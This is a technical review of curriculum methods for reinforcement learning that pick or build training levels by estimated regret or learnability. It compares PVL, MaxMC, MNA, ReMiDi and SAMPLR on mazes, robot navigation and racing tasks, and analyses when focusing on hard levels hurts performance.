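Methods that choose levels by regret have to estimate it. PAIRED estimates it with a rival agent, while level replay and ACCEL use a score computed from the policy's own attempts, which takes less computation. If the score is wrong, the method stores the wrong levels, and the minimax regret guarantee does not apply to the policy it produces.

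### Two stand-ins for regret

Both of the common scores depend on a value network, which algorithms such as PPO train alongside the policy. From the agent's current observation $o_t$, the network predicts the return still to come, $V(o_t)$. Its error at a single step is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t),$$

which is positive when the step went better than the network predicted.

Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step to the end of the attempt, replaces any negative total with zero, and averages the results over the $T$ steps:

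$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big).$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors lose weight. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the policy has ever achieved on the level:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

MaxMC has a clear rationale because $R_{\max}$ stands in for the best achievable return and $V$ for the policy's current return. PVL is harder to justify. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that a high PVL means the agent did better than expected, but PVL is meant to find levels where the policy falls short.

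Errors in the value network's predictions make both scores wrong. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, and the policy always solves the maze in four steps. The temporal-difference errors from step $t$ onwards then add up to the final return minus $V(o_t)$. The agent sees only a few squares at a time, and the first ones look like the start of many harder mazes, so the network predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 over the four steps. The differences from the final return of 1 are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Both scores equal the average of these differences, 0.375, even though the policy has nothing left to learn in this maze.

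Two more mazes extend the example. The policy solves one of them half the time, but the network's prediction is too high, at 0.7 throughout. The other is a long labyrinth with a solution the policy has never found, and the network predicts 0.2.

| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
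| Never solved | 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both scores rank the three mazes in the reverse order of their true regret. Different predictions would change the scores but wouldn't fully fix the problem. After the policy has solved a maze once, MaxMC in this setting is 1 minus the network's average prediction for that maze, so the ranking of such mazes depends only on how low those averages are. A solvable maze that the policy has never solved can't score above zero, however large its regret.

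### What the scores selected

Rutherford and colleagues checked the scores on JaxNav, their own navigation task. It resembles the grid maze, but the agent is a small wheeled robot that senses walls with a laser scanner and has limits on how fast it can turn and accelerate, so even a short route can be hard to drive.

One experiment took the best policy trained by level replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. It then ran the policy on these levels again to compute their MaxMC and PVL scores. MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight positive one with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as half-solved ones. On a solvable level where the only outcomes are success and failure, regret is roughly the failure rate, so a score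 that rises with success tends to be higher where regret is lower.

These correlations are weak and come from one policy. The contents of the stores are better evidence. The figures below are averages over all of training and three runs. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by replay, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
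| Stored by replay, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Selected for learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The rows involve different policies, and the random levels include some that are impossible to solve, which lowers their mean. But judging by the medians, the policies had mastered a typical stored level about as thoroughly as a typical random one. Despite the scoring and sorting, they were practising on levels no more instructive than random draws.

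That may explain why replay and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization in the team's test with four robots, which had to cross the same map without colliding. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the underlying problem, because an agent that sees so little of its surroundings can't predict its return well.

### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability selects levels by measuring success directly, without using the value network. It draws 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps without updating it. It then scores each level as p(1-p), where p is the observed success rate, and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring levels. The policy trains for 50 updates on batches of 256 levels before the method replaces the whole list.

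By default, half of each batch comes from the list and the other 128 levels are fresh random draws, so the standard method is half domain randomization. The published grid-maze runs kept this default, but the JaxNav runs trained only on selected levels. When the team varied the share of selected levels, using them alone seemed to work better in JaxNav, while an even mix did slightly better in the grid mazes.

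The formula multiplies the success rate p, which is the chance that an attempt gives the algorithm a success to reinforce, by 1-p, which is how much the success rate can still rise. The product is also the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, so the algorithm has the most varied results to compare when the policy succeeds half the time.

This reasoning fails when the outcome depends on luck. The maze whose gate usually stays locked still has a learnability of 0.16 under a perfect policy. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in how the environment responds.

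The extra scoring attempts took little time in these experiments. Training one JaxNav policy with them took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomization and 84 for robust replay. The simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics chip, and the scoring attempts skip the time-consuming step of updating the policy. They would take much longer with a slow simulator.

### Testing each policy on its own worst levels

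In its main test, the team runs each policy on 10,000 solvable levels, then again on the levels where that policy did worst. It reports the success rate in the second run as CVaR.

Without a repeat run, chance can make a policy appear to have weak spots that it doesn't have. Suppose a policy solves every level 90 percent of the time. In a first run of ten attempts per level, it would succeed six times or fewer on about 128 of the 10,000 levels by chance alone. The worst 100 levels would show an average success rate of about 58 percent in that run. In the second run, the same levels would show about 90 percent, their true rate.

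The repeat run removes the bias from the score, but the selection is still biased. Some levels will have been chosen only because of bad luck in the first run, and some of the truly worst levels will have been missed because of good luck. The reported figure therefore tends to be a little too high, and more attempts in the first run would reduce the error.

In single-robot JaxNav, the methods had similar average success rates over all 10,000 levels because each solved the great majority of them. They differed more on the hardest levels, and Sampling for Learnability had the highest success rate on the worst x% of levels for a wide range of x. In the grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly ahead on the worst random ones. Looking only at the averages would give the impression that the choice of training levels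 hardly mattered.

Each policy has its own worst levels, so the team also compared the policies in pairs on the same levels. All the methods solved many of the levels almost every time. On the rest, Sampling for Learnability more often had the higher success rate.

It also performed best with four robots, both on hand-designed maps and on 100 random ones. Every method in that comparison had the same number of policy updates, but a run of this one took about 25 hours on one type of machine, compared with 18 for ACCEL. In a third setting, a grid world with three million sets of rules, it beat both replay and domain randomization, using the same computing time as replay.

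Sampling for Learnability's advantage over broad training depended on how demanding the levels were. With the maximum number of walls halved, it kept its lead in JaxNav, but all the methods performed about equally in the grid mazes. A grid maze with few walls is easy, whereas a tight corner can be hard for the JaxNav robot even on an open map.

### The target or the estimate?

If the scores picked the wrong levels, regret might be a poor target, or the scores might estimate it poorly. Rutherford and colleagues separated these possibilities with a method they call perfect regret. It works like Sampling for Learnability, except that it draws only solvable levels and scores each by 1-p, which is close to the true regret for such levels.

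Perfect regret matched Sampling for Learnability in single-robot JaxNav, both in the tail and on the hand-designed maps. So regret was a good guide on this task, and the problem was in how it was estimated. The same score did badly when the team included unsolvable levels in the sampling. A maze with no route to the goal has a success rate of 0, so it gets the top score of 1, although its true regret is 0. The name "perfect regret" is accurate only if something else removes the unsolvable levels. A quick search for a route can do that in a maze, but many tasks have no such check.

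JaxNav may also have made this score look better. The robot earns small rewards for moving closer to the goal, so it can learn something from a level it has never finished. In a maze that rewards only arrival, 1-p would be highest on the levels that give the algorithm no signal.

Swapping the scores between methods also suggested that the problem lay in the estimates. Replay and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and Sampling for Learnability got worse when it used PVL.

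The shape of the learnability score seems to matter less than the levels it excludes. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate above 0 and below 1 did worse than p(1-p), but it still beat replay and ACCEL in JaxNav. It also beat replay in the grid world with many rules, where the team could not run ACCEL. A score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did best in JaxNav, and one that peaked at 0.99 did poorly. Researchers have since used learnability in other methods, including the one in *Dreaming in Code*, while others have gone back to improving the regret estimate.

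### Adding prediction errors

*TRACED*, from 2025, keeps ACCEL's cycle of storing and editing levels and changes only the score. It splits regret at a single step into the error in the estimated value, the reward lost immediately, and the value lost later. PVL reflects only the error in the estimated value. The value lost later depends partly on how well the agent's model of the world matches the real one, so the method trains a second network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. Its regret estimate is PVL plus a weighted average of that network's errors.

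The method also favors levels where practice seems to help elsewhere. Let $D_j(k)$ be the latest regret estimate for level $j$ after round $k$, and let $\mathcal T_{k+1}$ be the levels that the policy replays in the next round. A level $i$ that the policy practised in round $k$ earns the credit

$$\mathrm{CL}_i(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T_{k+1}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal T_{k+1}}\big[D_j(k)-D_j(k+1)\big].$$

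The right-hand side is the average fall in estimated regret, which is the same for every level in the round. The credit is therefore rough, and it can distinguish between two levels only if they appear alongside different levels over many rounds.

On 12 unfamiliar mazes, TRACED solved an average of 66 percent over ten runs after 10,000 updates. Domain randomization solved 23 percent after the same number of updates and 41 percent after 20,000. The longer randomization run is the fairer comparison because it took about 12 hours, close to TRACED's 14. Robust replay reached 65 percent after 20,000 updates and 32 hours, so TRACED's advantage over it is mostly speed.

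The researchers report TRACED's results only at 10,000 updates. They stopped there because, in longer trials with a single run each, the success of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after peaking. This is a reasonable explanation, but it means the result depends on knowing when to stop.

Most of the gain came from the prediction errors. In a separate comparison after 10,000 updates, ACCEL solved 49 percent of the mazes. Adding only the prediction errors raised this to 65 percent, adding only the transfer credit lowered it to 40 percent, and adding both raised it to 70 percent. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the difference between 65 and 70 percent could be noise.

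The new term may not measure regret. A robot that rolls past a flickering sign can't predict what it will see next, but it loses no reward as a result. *TRACED* lists highly random environments as a limitation for this reason. The term did clearly bring in harder levels sooner. In the two-legged walking task, 15 percent of TRACED's stored terrains exceeded at least two of four difficulty thresholds after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL had stored none that did even after 20,000.

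### Counting missed chances

A 2026 score called maximised negative advantage (MNA) reverses the logic of PVL and looks for attempts that went worse than they might have. It comes from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. At each step, the program looks ahead over the next $n$ steps of the recorded attempt and finds the most promising point. It then subtracts what the agent ended up with:

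$$\hat G^{(n)}_t=\max_{0\le m\le n}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^m V(o_{t+m})\Big]-\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^n V(o_{t+n})\Big].$$

If an agent reaches a point where the network predicts a return of 0.8 and then fails, the shortfall is 0.8. MNA averages this shortfall over different values of $n$ and over all the steps. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, the highest predicted return can't exceed the best achievable return, so the estimate made at the start of a level doesn't overstate the regret.

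Real networks make overoptimistic predictions, which could give an unsolvable level a high score. The program therefore sets the score to zero for any level the policy has never solved.

In the mastered maze, the predictions only rise and the agent receives the full return they predicted, so MNA is 0. In the half-solved maze, successful attempts score 0 and failed ones 0.7, for an average of 0.35. The labyrinth scores 0 because the policy has never solved it. MNA therefore ranks the half-solved maze first of the three, as learnability does, and both give the labyrinth 0 even though its true regret is highest.

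The table shows each method's success rate on hand-designed tests, averaged over eight runs. In the second column, the agent has to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. The third column uses 20 puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. DEGen is a new way of building levels, described below.

| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
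|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Replay, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Replay, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

In the maze task with a key, replay did much worse or much better than training on random mazes, depending on the score it used. Random mazes in this task contain a key and a door, but the agent can usually walk around the door, so only a small share of mazes require the key. Policies trained on random mazes still solved about half the tests. Replay with PVL solved 3 percent, probably because it filled its store with mazes that the policy could already solve without the key. The same replay method with MNA solved 84 percent.

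The results were different in Sokoban, where most random puzzles are unsolvable because a single box out of reach is enough to make them so. Domain randomization learned nothing there that helped on the tests. MNA was no better than MaxMC when used with replay, and much worse when used with ACCEL. The paper suggests that MaxMC may suit tasks where a large share of the solvable random levels are already hard, but it doesn't test this explanation. No estimator was best in every case, and a designer with a new task can't tell from these results which one to choose.

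### Building the maze as the agent explores

Changing the score doesn't help if the random generator rarely produces useful levels. A builder trained to produce such levels could help, but PAIRED's builder had to place dozens of blocks before it received any reward. Dynamic environment generation (DEGen) rewards the builder sooner. The maze starts blank, and the builder fills in squares only as they enter the agent's 5 by 5 view, finishing them before the agent's next move.

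The regret estimate is an average over the steps of an attempt, so the program can reward the builder for each stretch as it happens. The builder never builds squares that the agent doesn't see, so those squares add no noise. The agent's wandering also makes the mazes more varied.

DEGen made a trained builder competitive. Its policies solved 96 percent of the ordinary test mazes and 93 percent of those with a key. A builder that used MNA but laid out the whole maze in advance produced policies that solved 34 and 8 percent, well below domain randomization. DEGen also needs the MNA score. When its builder trained on PVL or MaxMC instead, the policies were at best as good as those from domain randomization.

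The advantage of building levels over selecting them grew with the size of the training mazes. On 21-by-21 grids with a key, DEGen's policies solved 80 percent of the tests, compared with 43 percent for replay and 31 percent for ACCEL, both using MNA. In a larger grid, a random maze is less likely to have a door that the agent needs to open. The comparison leaves out domain randomization, so it doesn't show how broad training compared at that size.

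A DEGen run took about 26 hours, compared with 11 for domain randomization and 7 for replay. DEGen also requires a task where the program can determine which part of the level the agent is about to see. This is easy in a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera, or for a property such as friction that affects the whole level at once.

### Moving on when a level is solved

A program can also avoid mastered levels without estimating regret. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) assume that the designer can say which changes make a level harder, such as adding blocks to a maze. Their method, PATH, keeps thousands of mazes in progress, each starting as an empty room. When the policy's average return in a maze passes a threshold, PATH adds one to five blocks. If the policy hasn't passed the threshold after 25 rounds of practice, PATH replaces the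 maze with another empty room.

After 200 of these sequences end, PATH switches to a second stage that chooses among the mazes by PVL. The second stage never began in the main maze experiment, so the maze results below did not depend on a regret estimate. Each figure is the percentage solved, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Domain randomization | Replay | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hand-designed mazes | 66 | 79 | 84 | 98 |
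| 1,000 random mazes | 95.0 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| 1,000 random terrains for a walking robot | 4.3 | 9.6 | 27.7 | 54.5 |

As in JaxNav, the methods have similar averages over random mazes, but domain randomization failed about eight times as many of these mazes as PATH. PATH took about 50 hours per run in the maze experiment, the same as domain randomization, so its advantage over domain randomization there can't come from extra computing time. Replay and ACCEL took twice as long.

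PATH's advantage over domain randomization may well come from its easy start. PATH begins with empty rooms, while domain randomization used mazes with 0 to 60 blocks from the first update. Gilewicz and colleagues found that random terrain of mixed difficulty could come close to ACCEL, but Liu and Chen did not test a comparable easier mix of mazes. They did test the order of the levels in a shorter experiment. When half of PATH's steps led to a random maze instead of a slightly harder one, success on the hand-designed mazes fell from 76 to 43 percent. Domain randomization reached 18 percent in the same time.

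The policy also did better when it left each level once it had solved it. In the walking task, one version of the method gave every terrain 20 rounds of practice whatever the result. Its average return over six types of terrain was 217, compared with 246 for the normal version and 67 for domain randomization. On random terrains from the full range, many of them unsolvable, its average return was −6, compared with 43 for the normal version.

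The evidence for the second stage, which uses PVL, is weaker. In the shorter maze experiment, where both stages ran, PATH solved 76 percent of the mazes with the second stage and 70 percent without it, with a standard error of about 10 points. It solved 59 percent when it used PVL from the start. On the walking robot, where the second stage began after 8,000 updates, policies trained without it improved quickly and then leveled off on some terrains, while those trained with it kept improving.

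Liu and Chen also tested the methods on Leaper, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. PATH solved 66 percent of the test levels, domain randomization 57 percent, ACCEL 51 percent and replay 45 percent. The standard errors are as high as 16 percentage points, so the order is uncertain. Liu and Chen suggest that domain randomization did well because the training set held only 300 levels, and uniform sampling could already cover most of them.

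## When does the focus on hard levels harm performance on the others?

Even if a program could measure regret exactly and always trained on the levels where it is highest, the policy could still do badly on the rest. Training can stall on levels where the policy has nothing left to learn, and it can teach the policy the wrong probabilities for things it can't observe. Both problems come from levels that look the same to the policy but require different actions.

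### Two identical junctions

Beukman and colleagues illustrate stalled learning with a pair of T-mazes. In each, the agent stands at a junction and has to turn left or right towards a goal it can't see. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for turning the correct way and −1 otherwise. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which give 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

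Let $q$ be the probability that the policy turns left. Its expected return is $2q-1$ when the goal is on the left and $1-2q$ when it is on the right. The best achievable return is 1 in both cases, because regret compares the policy with one that happens to make the correct turn every time. The two regrets are therefore

$$1-(2q-1)=2(1-q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-2q)=2q.$$

Lowering one regret raises the other. The larger of the two is smallest at $q=1/2$, where both equal 1. Training cannot reduce the larger one below 1, and this remaining amount is called irreducible regret.

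Regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so a policy that turns left half the time in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none. Minimax regret ranks these two policies as equally good. The adversary gets the most reward by choosing only T-mazes, half of each kind. Training has then reached its equilibrium and the guarantee holds in full, but the policy no longer trains on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

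Regret excludes a maze with a sealed goal but not the T-mazes. Each T-maze is easy on its own, but mastering both is impossible, and a score computed one level at a time can't detect that.

The damage depends on how large the irreducible regret is. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 0.2 and −0.2, the adversary would keep choosing ordinary mazes until the policy's regret on all of them had fallen to 0.2, and learning would stall only then. Because minimax regret does not weight levels by their probability, one such pair among millions of levels is enough to cause the stall.

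Selecting by learnability doesn't reliably avoid this problem either. A policy that turns left half the time succeeds in half its attempts at each T-maze, so both mazes get the highest possible learnability score, 0.25. The scores would drop to zero if the policy always turned the same way, but training equally on both mazes favors neither direction. Rutherford and colleagues' default method also trains on random levels, which would at least keep some ordinary mazes in training.

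### Starting again on the remaining levels

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose keeps the minimax-regret policy on the levels that produced it and repeats the process on the others. They call the objective Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. The first round is ordinary minimax regret, which yields a policy $\pi$ and a set of levels $\Theta'$ that the adversary chooses at equilibrium. In the next round the adversary may choose only levels outside $\Theta'$, and the policy must take the form

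$$\pi'(a\mid h)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid h) & \text{if history } h \text{ can occur when } \pi \text{ acts on a level in } \Theta',\\ \text{any choice} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The rounds continue until the adversary has chosen every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the even mix at the T-junctions. The second round uses only ordinary mazes. Their walls look different from those at the T-junctions, so the policy can learn to solve them.

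Each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged, because the policy behaves as before on them. The largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because the policy could always keep its old behavior. The final policy is therefore still a minimax-regret policy over the full set of levels, and usually a better one. Beukman and colleagues also prove that its actions are consistent with some beliefs about which level it is in, updated by Bayes' rule.

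However, the policy is only guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case regret on the ordinary mazes among policies that keep the earlier behavior. A policy without that constraint might have lower regret. For example, if an ordinary maze begins with exactly the same view as a T-maze, the policy must still turn at random there, even if turning left would always be better in the ordinary maze.

Minimizing the largest regret afresh after every new observation can increase regret over the whole game, as Beukman and colleagues show with a bet. A policy must stake $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is correct 99 percent of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, for a regret of $2. A policy that recalculated after the signal would still count both levels as possible, however unlikely one had become, and would bet on each half the time.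 Its regret over the whole game would be $100. A policy avoids this problem if it changes its behavior only after histories that the earlier levels never produce.

### ReMiDi and what it costs

The algorithm for this objective, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), builds on robust replay. In the maze experiments, it runs replay normally for 1,000 rounds and then starts a new store of levels. For each candidate level, it checks whether the agent's history there could also have come from a level in an earlier store. If the whole history matches, it rejects the level. If only the beginning matches, it accepts the level but trains the policy only on the part that differs.

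A small experiment isolates the effect using six levels, each with a single choice between two actions, and an adversary that measures regret exactly. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret found the best action in every level. When the levels shared observations in pairs, one pair had an irreducible regret of 1, while regret in each of the other two could be at most 0.175. The ordinary adversary soon chose only the first pair, and regret on the others stayed above the lowest achievable level. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable regret on all three pairs.

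In a larger test, half of all randomly generated levels were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes. Robust replay with exact regret scores trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on the standard hand-designed test mazes. ReMiDi moved on from T-mazes after its first store of levels and solved more of the test mazes. It also solved more when the adversary could blindfold the agent instead of giving it T-mazes, although replay still solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

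A game with 64 levers, one of them correct, shows how weak the minimax-regret guarantee can be. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. The best policy on the hidden levels is to guess, which gives an average return of about −9.7 and a regret of about 19.7. A policy that guesses there can pull a wrong lever on every visible level and still satisfy minimax regret, because its regret on those levels is only 2. After training, ReMiDi and robust replay both chose correctly about one time in 64 when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always right, while robust replay was still effectively guessing.

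The robot experiment mixed ordinary walking levels with levels where the robot had to guess the sign of one motor command and received a reward of 10,000 or −10,000 depending on the guess. The table gives the average return on undisturbed walking over ten runs. The lowest-return method uses the same replay system but stores the levels with the worst returns.

| Robot | Robust replay | Lowest return | ReMiDi |
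|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain large irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They also did not compare ReMiDi with domain randomization, which, in the maze and lever tasks, would have done half its training on the levels that replay neglected. The results therefore show that ReMiDi fixes regret-based selection, but not that it beats broad training.

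ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories each earlier level could produce. The program could compute them exactly in these deterministic simulators, but elsewhere it would need a learned model. In theory, the method must reach a separate equilibrium in every round, and there can be as many rounds as levels. In practice, Beukman and colleagues gave each round a fixed amount of training and used two to four stores. They trained one network throughout, so later updates can still interfere with what it learned earlier.

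Accurate regret estimates make stalling more likely, which is a problem for research that tries to improve them. Beukman and colleagues suggest that current methods partly hide this effect because they use rough scores, which don't consistently identify the levels with the highest regret.

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* reports a similar pattern in a benchmark not designed to produce it. In Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics tasks, replay kept prioritizing levels with low learnability and low success rates, most clearly in the most complex version. The researchers did not establish that the regret was irreducible. When they limited the size of the network's weights and changed how it predicted returns, performance improved under the same selection rule. So at least part of the problem was that the network had become worse at learning, which refining the objective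 wouldn't fix.

### Two doors and the wrong odds

The T-mazes harm performance on other levels by replacing them in training. Selecting levels for high regret can also skew the probabilities of something the policy can't see, as happened in the maze with a fork. The policy then gets worse even on the levels it trains on.

Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind door A in 80 percent of deployment levels and behind door B in the other 20 percent. The policy can't see which, and may open only one. If it opens A with probability $a$, its average return in deployment is

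$$0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.2+0.6a,$$

so the best policy always opens A and earns 0.8.

A policy that opens door A with probability $a$ has a regret of $1-a$ on door-A levels and $a$ on door-B levels. If it always opens A, its regret is 0 on door-A levels and 1 on door-B levels, so the adversary selects door-B levels. Training on those makes the policy open B more often. Once it opens B more than half the time, door-A levels have the higher regret and the adversary switches to them. The two regrets are equal only at $a=1/2$, with equal numbers of both kinds of level in training. The policy then earns 0.5 on every level, and therefore also in deployment.

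The policy has lost 0.3 per attempt, although it has learned everything it can from its training data.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift and identifies when it matters. Given a history $h$, the probability of each level is

$$P(\theta\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(h\mid\theta).$$

If the history is possible on only one level, that level has probability 1 given the history, however often the adversary selects it. Changing $P(\theta)$ then does no harm as long as the level still appears in training. Oversampling long mazes with visible walls is harmless in this sense. At the doors, the history is equally likely on both kinds of level, so the policy's estimate of which kind it is on depends only on the odds in training.

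The simplest correction is to take the hidden feature out of the adversary's control. The adversary still chooses the maze leading to the doors, but the program places the reward behind A with probability 0.8 in every maze. This works if the hidden feature affects only the final reward. It is less suitable for something like invisible ice on a road, which affects every part of a drive. A policy trained with ice only at its natural rate gets little practice recovering from skids.

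### How SAMPLR keeps the odds right

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the adversary oversample rare conditions but corrects what the policy learns from them. It uses robust replay to pick levels. At every step, it calculates how likely each set of hidden features would be in deployment, given everything the policy has observed. It draws a new set from those probabilities, simulates the policy's next action under it, and trains the policy on the resulting reward and next state.

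In the door example, the adversary might choose a level with the reward behind B. When the policy opens A, the program redraws the reward's location, with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, instead of using the actual one. Opening A therefore earns 0.8 on average in training, whichever levels the adversary chooses.

The researchers tested the full method on a car-racing game with invisible patches of frictionless ice. Each track has its own rate of ice, drawn from a distribution with a mean of about 6 percent. If the car has crossed $n$ sections of track and $k$ of them were icy, the expected rate on the rest is

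$$\frac{1+k}{16+n}.$$

After 5 icy sections out of 20, for example, the estimate is 6/36, or about 17 percent. A second simulator copies the car's position and motion, redraws the ice on the sections ahead using the updated distribution, and simulates the action. The car still gets into unusual skids on an unusually icy track, but the training update scores each action by what would normally follow from that situation in deployment.

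The table shows average returns over ten runs on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. "Fixed odds" is the simpler correction, in which the adversary doesn't control the ice. At higher rates of ice, the policies face conditions that are rare in training.

| Ice on the track | Domain randomization | Robust replay | Fixed odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
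| 20 percent | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40 percent | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60 percent | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80 percent | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Uncorrected replay did worst in every row of the table. SAMPLR matched the simpler correction under normal conditions and beat it on icier tracks, so its added complexity helps mainly in rare, extreme conditions. Still, every method did badly once most of the track was ice.

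In the experiment, replay showed the policy less ice than domain randomization did, probably because a good driver scores much more on a dry track and so has more return to lose there. Replay's poor result therefore doesn't come from the danger that *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* describes, in which a curriculum shows a driver too much ice and makes it drive slowly in good weather. A designer can't assume that selecting for regret will at least make a policy cautious.

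In an earlier experiment, the agent had to choose between two fruits after passing through up to eight rooms with locked doors. The apple was correct on 70 percent of levels and paid 3, while the banana was correct on the rest and paid 10. Always choosing the banana earns 3.0 on average, against 2.1 for the apple. Domain randomization trained on the right odds but levelled off at a return of about 1.0, because it struggled to learn the route through the rooms. Robust replay did worst. Replay with fixed odds for the fruit learned to solve levels with more rooms and to choose the banana at the end. The focus on useful levels therefore helped here, provided that it didn't change the odds of each fruit being correct.

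Replay failed in this task because it never settled at the minimax-regret equilibrium. The share of training levels where the apple was the correct choice swung widely, and the better choice kept changing. At the equilibrium, a policy that always reaches the fruit would choose the apple in 3 out of 13 attempts and earn about 2.8, far more than replay did.

SAMPLR requires a simulator it can reset to any state. It also has to know the deployment odds of the hidden features, though not of the visible ones. The racing experiment gave it the exact distribution of ice and a perfect simulator for the redrawn conditions, so the results don't show how well it works with estimates. If the assumed odds are wrong, the correction trains the policy on them anyway.

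SAMPLR's guarantee also differs from ordinary minimax regret. At equilibrium, the policy is close to the best possible on every level, but only when its choices are judged by the deployment odds. A policy that always opens door A can meet this standard and still have a regret of 1 on door-B levels. ReMiDi would keep the even mix at the doors and improve behavior elsewhere, whereas SAMPLR changes the choice at the doors. However, Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR assumes the adversary still selects every kind of level that occurs in deployment, which fails when training stalls on the T-mazes.

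### When levels conflict

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a bound that covers both problems. Let $D$ be the deployment distribution and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the trained policy misses the lowest possible worst-case regret. Then its average return in deployment falls short of the best possible by at most

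$$\varepsilon+\Big(\min_\pi\max_\theta \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\Big)-\Big(\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\big]\Big).$$

The difference between the last two terms is the irreducible regret gap. For the doors, the lowest worst-case regret is 0.5 and the lowest average regret in deployment is 0.2, so the gap is 0.3, which is exactly what the policy loses. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, the lowest average regret is 0. The lowest worst-case regret is still 1 because of the T-mazes, so the gap is 1. Regret in the ordinary mazes can't exceed 0.9, so the bound allows complete failure.

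If one policy can achieve the best return on every level, both terms are zero. A policy with nearly minimal worst-case regret then also has a nearly optimal average return under any deployment distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the converse for policies that can observe the whole level, showing that any policy that is nearly optimal under every distribution must also be a minimax-regret policy. In that setting, the worst-case and average objectives don't conflict, although training may still fail to achieve either.

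*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden information causes irreducible regret only if situations that look alike have no best action in common. An agent that can't tell which of two rooms it is in loses nothing if the exit is on the left in both, so the two rooms don't conflict. A conflict can also disappear if the agent can find out in time which situation it is in. With a window beside each door, a policy could learn to look first, and oversampling door-B levels would teach it to. The conflict remains if looking takes too long to be worthwhile.

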